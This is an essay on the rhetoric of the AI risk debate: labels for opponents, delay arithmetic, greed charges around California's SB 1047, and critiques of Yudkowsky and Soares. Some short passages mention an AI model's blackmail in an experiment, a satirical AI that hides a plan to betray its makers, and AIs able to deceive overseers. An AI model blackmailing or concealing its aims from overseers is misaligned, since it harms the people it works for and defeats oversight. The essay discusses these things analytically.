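Advocates also misjudge what other people believe, even people close to them. Rob Bensinger works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He once assumed a reviewer thought that AI alignment was going well and that the leading companies were sensible. Another safety advocate pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important", and said he understood the reviewer to put it at about 5%. Bensinger thanked him for the correction.

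"Suicidal" comes closer to describing the executives, since they admit to a serious risk, but it doesn't fit them either. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% sees an 80% chance that things will turn out well. A higher estimate of the risk wouldn't be enough to justify the word, since nobody calls a heart patient suicidal for choosing an operation she has a 40% chance of surviving if the alternative is certain death. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, because they have less time to wait. On his analysis, even extreme impatience for it may come from a strong wish to stay alive.

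"Reckless" is often the accurate word. In criminal law, roughly, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good enough reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. An executive who names a 20% risk and carries on knows about it, so whether he is reckless depends on his reason, for instance that a less careful rival would build the same technology first. A critic can dispute that reason on the evidence. Someone who puts the risk at zero can't be reckless in this sense. He may be negligent if he never looked at the arguments that AI is dangerous, but if he studied them and found them weak, he is at worst mistaken.

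### What a delay would cost

An optimist who admits to a 1% risk needs a reason for running it, and part of the dispute over that reason is arithmetic. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 50% risk to 4 billion. About 60 million people die each year. (Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million.)

Suppose that AI would end all death on the day it arrived, and that a delay would remove the whole risk. Both assumptions are extreme. The first favours haste and the second favours waiting. A delay of *T* years then costs 60 million × *T* lives and saves *p* × 8 billion, where *p* is the risk. The two are equal when

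*T* = (*p* × 8,000 million) / 60 million a year.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Delay at which costs and savings are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 16 months |
| 10% | 800 million | 13 years |
| 25% | 2 billion | 33 years |
| 50% | 4 billion | 67 years |

A safety advocate who puts the risk from AI at 50% would calculate that delaying it by ten years loses 600 million lives and saves 4 billion. An optimist who puts the risk at 1% would calculate the same loss but only 80 million lives saved. Each could accuse the other of indifference to mass death, but both are making the same calculation to try to save lives, and they disagree only about the risk.

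The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI prevented only a tenth of all deaths, the break-even delay at 1% would rise from 16 months to 13 years. If waiting removed only a tenth of the risk, the delay would fall from 16 months to about seven weeks.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that AI kills everyone at once, launching superintelligence now gives more expected years of life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

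Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. His formula for the best delay is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Here *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after superintelligence, 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At the same rate, it is eight months for a starting risk of 20% and zero for a starting risk of 1%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best even at a starting risk of 50%, because waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

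The largest omission from these sums is future generations. Extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent the birth of everyone who might have come after them. Bostrom leaves future generations out on purpose. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned an analysis that minimised the risk of extinction but set it aside for length, and that it "might never get done". Haggstrom quotes a 2013 passage in which Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that reckoning, removing a 1% risk is worth at least 100 trillion lives, or about 1.7 million years of deaths at the present rate. That reckoning depends on whether people who may never be born count in the same way as people who exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and someone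 who thinks they don't is neither suicidal nor evil.

The calculations have smaller problems too. The table gives the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old the same weight. It leaves out other disasters that AI might prevent, and it assumes that a pause would work. Bostrom notes that a pause could fail if development moved to less scrupulous countries, if signatories cheated, or if hardware improved so much in the meantime that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended.

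Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any policy, though he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible upshot. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, dropped most of that caution and summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Haggstrom expected this kind of reading. He calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" and calls accelerationism, as things stand, "abhorrent". That word is strong, but it describes a position, and he supports it with the arguments about future people and consent. He also says that the paper's silence on consent suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". This criticism is of Bostrom himself, and it is weaker, because Bostrom could have left the subject out of a working paper for more ordinary reasons.

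### People who would welcome replacement

Some people would not mind if AI replaced humanity, and Haggstrom calls those who favour it "successionists". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, described effective accelerationism as a coalition of people he finds "very naïve" and others he finds "basically evil". The second group, which resembles Haggstrom's successionists, says that AI might kill everyone and that this would be fine if it decided to. The writer refuses to argue with them and responds only with an obscenity.

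He calls the others "naïve," which is condescending, but he argues with them at length. He grants that technology has improved almost every measure of human welfare and that critics of progress too often ignore the fall in infant deaths. He replies that most possible worlds would be deadly to humans, so the larger the leap, the more precisely people have to aim it. He also strengthens the accelerationists' case by suggesting that a well-aligned superintelligence might be the best protection against other man-made disasters. But he doesn't name anyone he considers "basically evil," so a reader who knows only that someone belongs to e/acc can't tell which half of the coalition that person is in.

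"Pro-extinction" can be a fair label for someone who has said, and still believes, that the end of humanity would be good or would be no loss. He might object only to its tone. Even then, anyone using the label should say what kind of ending the person accepts. Someone may be content for humans to merge with machines over many centuries, or to have fewer children and leave digital descendants, and still be horrified by an AI that kills people. "Would welcome humanity's replacement by AI" is longer, but it doesn't suggest that he wants anyone killed.

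E/acc's professed lack of allegiance to biological life does not justify calling its supporters suicidal, since Beff Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone. Tegmark said on Democracy Now! that Sam Altman had written of humans as the first species to create their own successor. That does not justify the label either, because parents create successors without hoping to die as a result.

Applying the label to other optimists is plainly wrong. Marc Andreessen wants AI to tutor children and cure diseases, and every benefit he promises goes to living people. Pope and Belrose count extinction as a risk, so they are not hoping for it. Bostrom accepts far higher risks than they do, but his whole calculation is about keeping existing humans alive. Even Haggstrom, who is furious with him, says outright that Bostrom has not joined the successionists.

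### Whether to call people evil

A commenter on LessWrong made the fullest case for condemning people and not just their work. Replying to a post that urged safety advocates to show more courage, he called for "the moral courage to label other people evil" when they do evil things. He argued that moral judgement applies to people, not to abstract forces such as competition, and that a parent who sees someone threaten her children denounces him and rallies others against him. If safety advocates say that AI companies endanger every child on Earth but refuse to denounce the people responsible, he said, the public will conclude that the danger isn't real. He also argued that human groups have always used shame and exclusion to enforce cooperation. He would treat AI developers as "traitors to our species" until shame and despair drove them out, and then let them redeem themselves by blowing the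 whistle on their employers.

The argument is serious, but its main weakness is in the part about children. Parents also take dangers seriously when nobody means any harm. If a well-meaning doctor is about to give a child ten times the right dose, her parents will shout and knock the syringe away, even if they don't think he is wicked. We would need evidence about persuasion to know whether the public doubts warnings that don't involve a villain.

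Another commenter answered with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Meir prayed for the death of some hooligans, and his wife Berurya told him to pray for an end to their sins instead. The commenter accepted "The work you're doing is evil" but not "You're evil", which he thought would close off communication and make it harder for people to change their minds gradually. He made exceptions for people who, after reflection, endorse killing everyone, and for a few prominent figures he named. A third participant pointed out that someone who does terrible things in one setting may behave decently in most others, and that an accuser who gets someone cast out can't undo it by saying "oops".

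The original commenter replied that a decade of courteous conversation between safety advocates and AI developers had failed. He also noted that the heads of the leading AI companies agree with him that the risk of extinction is significant. They push ahead regardless, he said, which makes them "utterly evil". This argument has force against an executive with a double-digit p(doom). But he also wants to stigmatise anyone who defends the industry on social media, and many of those people think the risk is tiny, so the argument doesn't apply to them. His list also includes people who do safety work inside the companies. One of them, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, joined the discussion and said that he works there precisely because he takes the risk seriously.

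Someone else brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The OpenAI researcher, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, said he would not engage with Nazi comparisons. Another participant suggested Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe despite having seen evidence that it was not. Midgley wanted to sell fuel and had no intention of poisoning anyone, so he is a much better comparison for a developer who brushes warnings aside, though still a poor one for an optimist who has looked at the warnings and answered them.

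Bensinger applies the word "evil" to an act. He writes that it is "an incredibly evil sort of thing to do by default" for a company to develop a technology that puts all of humanity at risk. "By default" leaves room for a defence, and he says that to begin to justify the act, a company would have to raise the loudest possible alarm, among dozens of other things. He argues that Anthropic has come nowhere near doing so. Anthropic could dispute his account of its public statements or explain why the standard is too high. In the same post, though, he calls Altman a "pathological liar" without offering any support there.

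Advocates who use the harshest words can reasonably argue that honesty sometimes requires them. A woman who believes that a project has an even chance of killing her children would misstate her belief if she called it "concerning", and listeners may conclude that she thinks the danger is mild. An optimist who demands a softer tone may be asking her to sound less worried than she is.

But her sincerity doesn't justify every strong word, because her opponents can be sincere too. If a sincere belief that many people will die were enough to justify an accusation of murder, Andreessen's accusation against those who would slow AI would also be justified. The LessWrong commenter called AI developers "traitors", and Trump used the same word when he threatened people who warn about AI. An advocate who wouldn't accept these words from the other side can't defend using them on the grounds that lives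 are at stake, since both sides believe that.

An advocate can state her whole belief without calling anyone suicidal or evil: "I think this work has an even chance of killing everyone. Nobody has the right to take that chance with other people's children, and the law should stop the people doing it."

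## Attributing greed to investors and companies

Accusing an investor of believing whatever pays him is milder than calling him evil, and easier to support because investments are often public knowledge. One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's reply to Marc Andreessen's first essay wrote that he disliked ad hominem arguments but would make an exception, because he suspected the essay was "a shill for his investments", like Andreessen's earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. Another reader of the same reply claimed that the public debate about AI safety existed because giant companies wanted regulation to protect their cartel. Andreessen's firm does invest in AI, and large companies do sometimes profit from regulation. But each reader had found only that somebody stood to gain, and assumed this explained that person's views.

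### Sinclair's razor

The novelist Upton Sinclair remarked that a man will struggle to understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. Contributors to LessWrong's wiki have turned the remark into a rule of thumb, *Sinclair's Razor*. It applies when someone who works in a field and knows the relevant material still doesn't believe a proposition X, despite evidence that ought to convince anyone who has thought about it enough. The razor suggests that he is pretending or has talked himself out of X to protect his position and its benefits. The entry calls this a "stock hypothesis template", meaning a possibility to consider rather than a finding.

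Suppose an advocate applies the razor to Dunn, the invented engineer who holds shares in an AI company and thinks AI will stay under human control. Here X is the claim that AI's makers will probably lose control of it. Before using the razor, she must show that the evidence for X ought to convince any informed person, which Dunn disputes. If she can show this, she can publish the evidence and doesn't need to explain his view by his shares. Otherwise, she is committing Bulverism. The razor is more useful later, when she is deciding whether to keep arguing with Dunn or how far to trust him on matters that only he can check.

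Greed is only one possible explanation for Dunn's opinion. He may have heard only a weak version of the argument, or picked it up from colleagues. An advocate who suspects that Dunn's shares influenced him can check whether he held the view before he bought them, and whether people who know as much but own no shares agree with him. The razor doesn't help with Quintin Pope, whose prize came from a funder of AI safety work.

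### The comparison with tobacco

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) quotes Sinclair for the same purpose. He argues that people find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe when their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction. He compares the industry to the tobacco companies that told the public cigarettes were safe, and to the oil companies that dismissed worries about the climate "despite knowing better". He also says that people who call themselves AI risk sceptics are "very smart, ethical human beings", and asks readers not to take anything in the paper as implying otherwise.

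The conflict of interest he describes is real, but his six kinds of sceptic leave out people who have read the best arguments and found them weak. The six are non-experts, experts in the wrong field, professional doubters, people who don't know the literature, people who know only a feeble version of it, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He gives this list before he replies to the sceptics' arguments. This is Bulverism, explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. The losses he says AI developers face, including "career, reputation, funding, prestige", could also affect a safety researcher whose field would shrink if people stopped worrying.

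Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, handled the same suspicion more carefully in 2018. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His main example of the political kind was the tobacco companies' strategy, adopted in the 1950s, of delaying regulation by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled. Baum asked whether anyone was using doubts about superintelligence in this way, and found little more than hints. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most were not attacking scholars who disagreed with them. Of 45 projects working towards artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks. He thought this could change if the technology became profitable and regulation threatened the profits.

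Baum's paper also shows what evidence the tobacco comparison needs. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed that the climate was warming while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have done nearly the opposite by publicly stating a double-digit p(doom). The comparison would fit a company that found a danger in its own tests and denied it. An advocate who makes the comparison should be able to say what the company found.

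### What a motive shows

A small calculation shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is safe. An unpaid expert calls systems safe 90% of the time when they are safe and 30% of the time when they are not. If she says this one is safe, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe | she says "safe") = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 75%.

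A second expert works for the company that built the system. He says "safe" 95% of the time when the system is safe and 85% of the time when it isn't. If the reader again starts from a 50% chance that the system is safe, hearing this raises it to only 0.475 / 0.9, or about 53%, so the reader learns little from him.

The weight of an expert's "safe" verdict depends on how much more likely the expert is to give it to a safe system than to a dangerous one. The unpaid expert is three times as likely, and the paid expert is only about 1.12 times as likely. It would take ten such paid experts, each judging independently, to move the reader as far as the unpaid expert does alone. Ten colleagues at one company don't judge independently, so in practice even ten would fall short.

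The expert's salary makes his reassurance very weak evidence of safety, but 53% is still more than 50%, so it isn't evidence of danger. His reassurance would be evidence of danger only if he said "safe" more often when the system is dangerous than when it is safe. This could happen if a company mentioned safety only to calm people after an accident. An advocate who believes a company behaves this way needs a record of what it said and when, because the salary alone doesn't show it.

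It also matters what the experts would have said if they were worried. The table starts with a 50% probability that the system is safe and gives the updated probability after each possible statement.

| Speaker | After "it is safe" | After "it is dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid expert | 75% | 12.5% |
| Paid expert | 53% | 25% |

The paid expert's reassurance shifts the reader's estimate by three percentage points, and his warning shifts it by 25. A reader who disregards everything he says because he is paid would disregard the warning too.

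These calculations apply only to claims taken on someone's word, not to tests that others can repeat. The percentages are also invented, and in a real dispute the two sides would disagree about which ones fit the expert.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects to the charge of greed. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined someone saying she opposes OpenAI's strategy because the company is selfishly gambling everyone's lives to make its own people immortal. He asked whether she would be giving her reasons honestly.

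He argues that a system powerful enough to end the world could presumably also cure diseases and reduce deaths, so people who delay it are risking lives too. He also argues that selfish people often do things that benefit others. Jeff Bezos very probably built Amazon to get rich, and millions of customers gained from it. Most people at OpenAI might likewise want money, status and fame, and still do good and sincerely believe they are doing it. So someone could support OpenAI's strategy for unselfish reasons, whatever its staff want for themselves.

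Barnett concludes that the word "selfish" adds nothing to the case against OpenAI. He says it persuades by appealing to a common prejudice that selfish motives are suspicious or cannot lead to good results. People rarely complain of selfishness when they like the outcome, even if the accusation would be true.

Finally, he thinks the word hides the belief on which the speaker's conclusion depends. He suspects that the speaker is often a longtermist, who gives great weight to future generations. It would be more honest, in his view, to say that OpenAI endangers future generations to improve the lives of people alive now. A listener who cared most about her own parents and children might then side with OpenAI.

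The Amazon example is the weakest part of this. Amazon's customers could shop elsewhere, and if the company had failed, its investors would have borne much of the loss. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who had no say. A company worth $100 billion might expect to earn $5 billion from a new model that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A board that looked only at the company's accounts would approve the release and expect to come out $4 billion ahead. The public might gain enough from the model to justify the risk, but the board couldn't tell from those accounts whether it would.

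An advocate can object to who pays for an AI company's mistakes without claiming that its board members are greedier than other business owners. Lawmakers can change who pays by making companies liable, but they have no such remedy for selfishness.

Barnett's suspicion about longtermism is right about only some advocates. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Most of the people who would die are already alive. By the simple calculations about delay in the previous section, a 10% risk of extinction justifies waiting up to 13 years for the sake of living people alone. Advocates who put the risk that high have no hidden interest in the unborn, and they differ from Barnett mainly in their estimate of the risk.

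By the same calculation, however, if the risk is 5%, living people stop gaining from a pause after about seven years. An advocate who accepts that risk estimate but wants a 30-year pause must want the other 23 years for someone else's sake, or expect much less from AI than the calculation assumes. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could extend lives by centuries, living people lose far more by waiting, and Barnett's suspicion would fit many more advocates. Those advocates should then say openly that they are asking people alive today to give something up.

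Barnett acknowledges other sources of disagreement, including p(doom). But he also claims to know people's unstated reasons, which is close to what he objects to. He writes that advocates who bring up job losses, when they wouldn't normally care about them, often seem to be looking for persuasive arguments rather than explaining what they think. A commenter replied that almost no other technology has threatened so many kinds of work at once, so the worry is understandable and poor evidence of dishonesty.

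Barnett's own company, Mechanize, has also faced the charge of greed. When its founders published their essay on "stories of doom", a reader on the forum suggested that their reasoning was motivated. Another participant replied that the same argument applies to AI safety advocates. He said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and his colleague Nate Soares $235,000, and that it would lose its donations if they announced that the risk was tiny. Others thought these salaries were modest for the AI industry, while Mechanize could make its founders billionaires if it succeeded. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had sharply changed the institute's public mission twice, and expected that he could do so again without losing his job.

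One of Mechanize's founders conceded that he stood to gain far more than Yudkowsky did. But he said he had argued against fears of AI in hundreds of posts and comments since 2023, and had no plan to start a company until shortly before he did. That is the right kind of evidence, since it shows that his views came before the company. It isn't conclusive because, as someone replied, motivated reasoning is largely self-deception. A participant regretted that only one comment by then had addressed the essay's substance.

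### The fight over California's SB 1047

Most documented accusations about money come from the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill. According to Fortune (2024), it would have required companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model to test it for safety and limit the risks they found. A company could have been liable if its safeguards fell below the accepted standard and its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

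Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation, accused the industry's leaders of wanting regulation "until someone tries to regulate them". Readers can check this charge of inconsistency, without assuming greed, by comparing what executives told the public with what they told legislators. But Lovely also suggested a financial motive for Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill, by mentioning its $6 billion from Google and Amazon. The article also quoted a researcher at a top company who said that safety colleagues, who earned their living from AI too, seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

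After the veto, Lovely went further in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), writing that the industry simply doesn't want regulation or liability, and that insiders "can't say this explicitly, so they make other arguments instead". Yet Andreessen Horowitz was fairly explicit in its letter to the bill's author, which said the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and described the firm as an AI investor with more than $35 billion in committed capital. Lovely makes a better point in brackets, that critics often attacked versions of the bill that didn't exist, a claim readers can check against the bill's text.

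The money did matter to one question, whom the investors spoke for. As Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, two of the bill's loudest opponents, both own stakes in OpenAI. Someone who hears them defend small start-ups is entitled to know that. But Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published after the veto, uses its headline to attribute his decision to pressure from the rich. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* makes the reverse complaint, that the safety movement "has been heavily backed by billionaires". Both camps have rich supporters, so that support can't show which camp is right. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, didn't help when he responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing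 EA things", a jibe at effective altruists that Fortune (2024) reports.

Some people on each side did better. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had reason to be angry with the two investment firms. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) objected to their statements but still called the firms "respected, talented organizations". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said at a conference in December 2024 that he should be a voice in AI policy but "should not drive the conversation", and admitted that in one case he had. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future, according to Fortune (2024).

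### Fei-Fei Li and Dan Hendrycks

An opponent and a supporter of the bill each had a conflict of interest. The opponent, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, warned in a Fortune opinion piece that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem". She had also founded World Labs, an AI start-up that raised $230 million in initial funding. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* names Andreessen Horowitz among the three investors that led the round.

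Safety advocates were therefore right about the link, but it was weaker than it sounds. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so World Labs would have had to spend nearly half its funding on a single model for the bill to apply. Li's investor had more at stake than she did because it owned a share of OpenAI.

Elsewhere in the Jacobin article, Lovely complains that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who relied on Li's piece had mentioned her start-up. The complaint is fair, because Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had cited Li as someone "viewed as California's top AI academic", and anyone who uses a scholar's standing to support an argument should also mention any facts that might qualify it.

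Li had also given arguments that didn't depend on her standing. In *Ok Dr. Li, it’s time to talk about California SB 1047*, Krietzberg mentions her funding before answering her, but his replies don't rely on it. She had said that a compulsory "kill switch" would hurt open-source AI, and he replies that the bill required only a means of shutting down models still under the developer's control. She had objected to holding developers liable when others misuse their models, and he replies that the state's attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

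Marcus made several of the same points in an open letter to Li without mentioning money. He added that under "the latest version" of the bill, the shutdown rule didn't cover open-source models outside the developer's control, so Li may simply have had an earlier draft in mind. He told her he was sure she had written in good faith. Marcus could also have been accused of a financial motive, since he signed the letter as the author of *Taming Silicon Valley*.

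Dan Hendrycks, on the other side, directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched that week with AI safety tools. It argued that these tools seemed well placed to provide the audit data the bill would require. Hendrycks's interest was more direct than Li's, because a bill his organisation had helped draft might have created customers for his company.

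Six days later Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not sell audits designed to satisfy it. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) later gave the same account of the criticism and his promise to divest. Hendrycks also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, for a salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

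Hendrycks's decision to give away his AI equity is strong evidence that he didn't support the bill for the sake of his shares. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the safety movement, puts the equity at about $20 million and says that "trolls" had tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. That word is unfair to the people who asked about his holding. A legislator would want to know if someone who wrote an auditing rule part-owned a company that might sell audits, and an advocate who thinks Li should have disclosed her investors can't dismiss the same question about Hendrycks as trolling.

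Both conflicts of interest were serious enough to disclose, but neither refuted anything Li or Hendrycks argued. The fact that Hendrycks gave up his stake and Li did not means little, because he could do so and continue his main work at the Center for AI Safety, whereas a founder who gives up her shares in her own start-up usually loses control of it. Li's interest became more important after the veto, when Newsom proposed that she lead a task force to draw up new safeguards. The public could check the claims in her article against the bill, but task force members use their judgement in private, and governments routinely ask people doing that kind of work what they own.

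### The calls to slow down in September 2026

A person's financial stake in AI doesn't show whether they will want to build it faster or slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress and describing it as "reckless" to build AI too fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed on the "need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." All three have a great deal of money or equity riding on AI, as does Andreessen, who had called slowing it down a form of murder.

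People who suspect greed can reply that the leading companies would gain from a slowdown because it would protect them from competitors, as Andreessen has long argued. That may be true, but then greed explains both why companies resisted SB 1047 in 2024 and why their leaders wanted restraint two years later. Since greed fits either position, accusers can't use it to predict which one a company will take unless they say in advance which rules would help which company.

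Amodei's proposals offer a way to test the suspicion that AI companies are acting out of self-interest. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, and Hindustan Times quotes Altman's promise that "we will do the same". Both companies would give up some secrecy by doing this. Amodei also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and checks on progress, which would bind competitors too. If the companies press for limits on others but let the evaluators' access lapse, that will be evidence of self-interest.

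The strength of a warning as evidence also depends on whether the person giving it gains from alarm or from reassurance. The paid expert in the earlier example had an incentive to reassure people, so his warning lowered the probability of safety from 50% to 25%. If he instead profited from alarm, and would issue a warning 60% of the time when the system is dangerous and 50% of the time when it is safe, his warning would lower the probability only to about 45%. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's essay as marketing is assuming figures like these, and ought to explain why Amodei would have written it even if he saw no danger.

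Self-interest may be easier to see in a smaller remark Amodei made to CNN. He said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but added that Anthropic was a "most responsible player" and that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but criticising the speed of the whole industry. In his letter, Coxon had named OpenAI and Anthropic and written that neither was acting responsibly. Readers can check this discrepancy without knowing what Amodei owns.

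## Dismissing optimists as unserious

Calling an optimist unserious implies that his belief needs neither an explanation nor an answer, whereas accusing him of greed at least offers an explanation. Dunn, an invented engineer, trusts developers to inspect and retrain their AI. One advocate might write that his argument is weak because retraining has failed in five cases, which she lists. That is ordinary criticism, and Dunn can contest the cases. Another might write that Dunn isn't worth answering, which could be true, but she should give her readers a reason. A third might post, "Dunn has checked the weights and they promised to behave." This shows her followers that she despises him but doesn't help them judge whether he is wrong.

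### Criticism, refusal and mockery

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the AI systems of the day as "very difficult to control and steer" and said that companies would not give such systems agency or connect them to the internet and let them do whatever they wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that these systems are hard to steer and that giving them agency would be crazy, but point out that companies are doing it anyway. Someone connected a language model called Truth Terminal to the internet and let it post what it liked on Twitter, and by 2025 many companies were talking about an "Age of Agents". The reply is blunt, but it passes all four tests. It describes events, quotes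 LeCun's own view and answers it, and an optimist could treat a safety advocate's failed forecast in the same way.

They are ruder about LeCun's proposal for a submissive AI, which they call "so short on specifics that it's hard to specifically critique". That is still a claim about the proposal, and anyone who can supply the specifics can refute it. They then say this is a common affliction of alignment "plans", using the quotation marks to sneer.

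Safety advocates can also have reasons for declining to debate an optimist. In December 2023 Forbes revealed the identity of the man who posts as Beff Jezos. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI from the safety side, condemned the magazine for doing so, though Jezos was his opponent, and reported Yudkowsky's view of a possible debate with Jezos. Yudkowsky said he could debate Jezos in theory but saw no clear subject, because they seemed to disagree only about whether the outcome was good, not about which actions lead to which outcomes.

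Yudkowsky gave a reason that others could check, and it looks wrong. The e/acc statement of principles predicts that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones, so nobody needs to worry about them. One of Mowshowitz's readers identified this forecast as a central crux. Mowshowitz's post also gave an example of what a factual disagreement would sound like, a prediction that AIs of almost any design would care about other sentient minds. A reader replied that, with caveats, this was "pretty much what I actually believe". Another thought a debate would have been valuable even if it ended in agreement about the outcomes.

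Jezos's conduct was a better reason to avoid him. According to Mowshowitz, Jezos responded to Dwarkesh Patel's offer of a debate with accusations of cryptocurrency grift, and had earlier backed out of debating Dan Hendrycks. Safety advocates can decline to debate him, but they still have to answer his arguments when someone more civil makes them.

Mowshowitz also mocked Jezos. "I mean, even by December 2023 standards, wow," he wrote. "This guy." He called e/acc the Waluigi to effective altruism's Luigi, a reference to a Nintendo hero and his spiteful double. He was more careful about the movement's members, reporting that only about 15% of those who use the label in surveys endorse the view he attributed to Jezos, though he added the jeering hashtag "#NotAllEAcc". He then guessed that the majority had not properly thought such scenarios through. He gave no evidence for this guess, which dismisses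 far more people than his joke about Jezos. However, he kept asking for the debate to happen and suggested moderators.

Yudkowsky and Soares use mockery in their supplement too. They imagine a young AI that keeps telling its makers it will one day betray them. The makers sigh that "AI alarmists" have contaminated its training data, and train it to keep quiet. In May 2026 Andreessen made a similar claim seriously, blaming doomer writing for the blackmail by Anthropic's model. The satire is right that an AI that stops announcing a plan may still have one. But it doesn't show that the writing had no effect, and readers who have laughed at the idea are less likely to look at the experiment that would settle the question.

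### The alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares titled Chapter 11 of their book "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (online supplement: *Resources for Chapter 11*). They are comparing present AI research to alchemy, which is unflattering because alchemists failed to make gold and didn't understand why.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with how companies make AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that the field first tried to discover the principles of intelligence and build from them, as aeronautical engineers study which shapes make good wings. When that stalled, researchers turned to a method that doesn't require such understanding. They fill a model with billions of random numbers and adjust each one, billions of times, in the direction that makes the right answer more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to watering a plant. A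 biologist can connect some genes with some traits but can't predict how a person will behave from their DNA, and AI engineers know even less about how the numbers in a model will make it behave.

Mowshowitz, who reviewed the book favourably in *Book Review*, illustrates how little experts can learn from a model's numbers. They can tell that a model has 405 billion parameters, much as they can tell from DNA that a person has blue eyes. He also accuses people of falsely telling Congress that "the black box nature of AIs has been solved". He should have named the witness, who could then have replied.

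The comparison to alchemy is supported by argument where it concerns method. Pope and Belrose would answer that developers can adjust every weight and repeat every experiment, with a better record of what changed than any alchemist could have kept. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and still say that being able to adjust something is different from understanding it.

The argument is thinner when they turn to the companies' plans for safety. They examine a few proposals, including LeCun's, Elon Musk's idea of an AI that seeks the truth, and the hope that AIs will solve the problem themselves. Their example against Musk's idea is striking. After his company told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could support, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They add that even a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything would be lethal, because happy,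 free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. They object to leaving the problem to AIs because an AI able to solve it would be clever enough to deceive, and people could not tell a sound solution from a trap.

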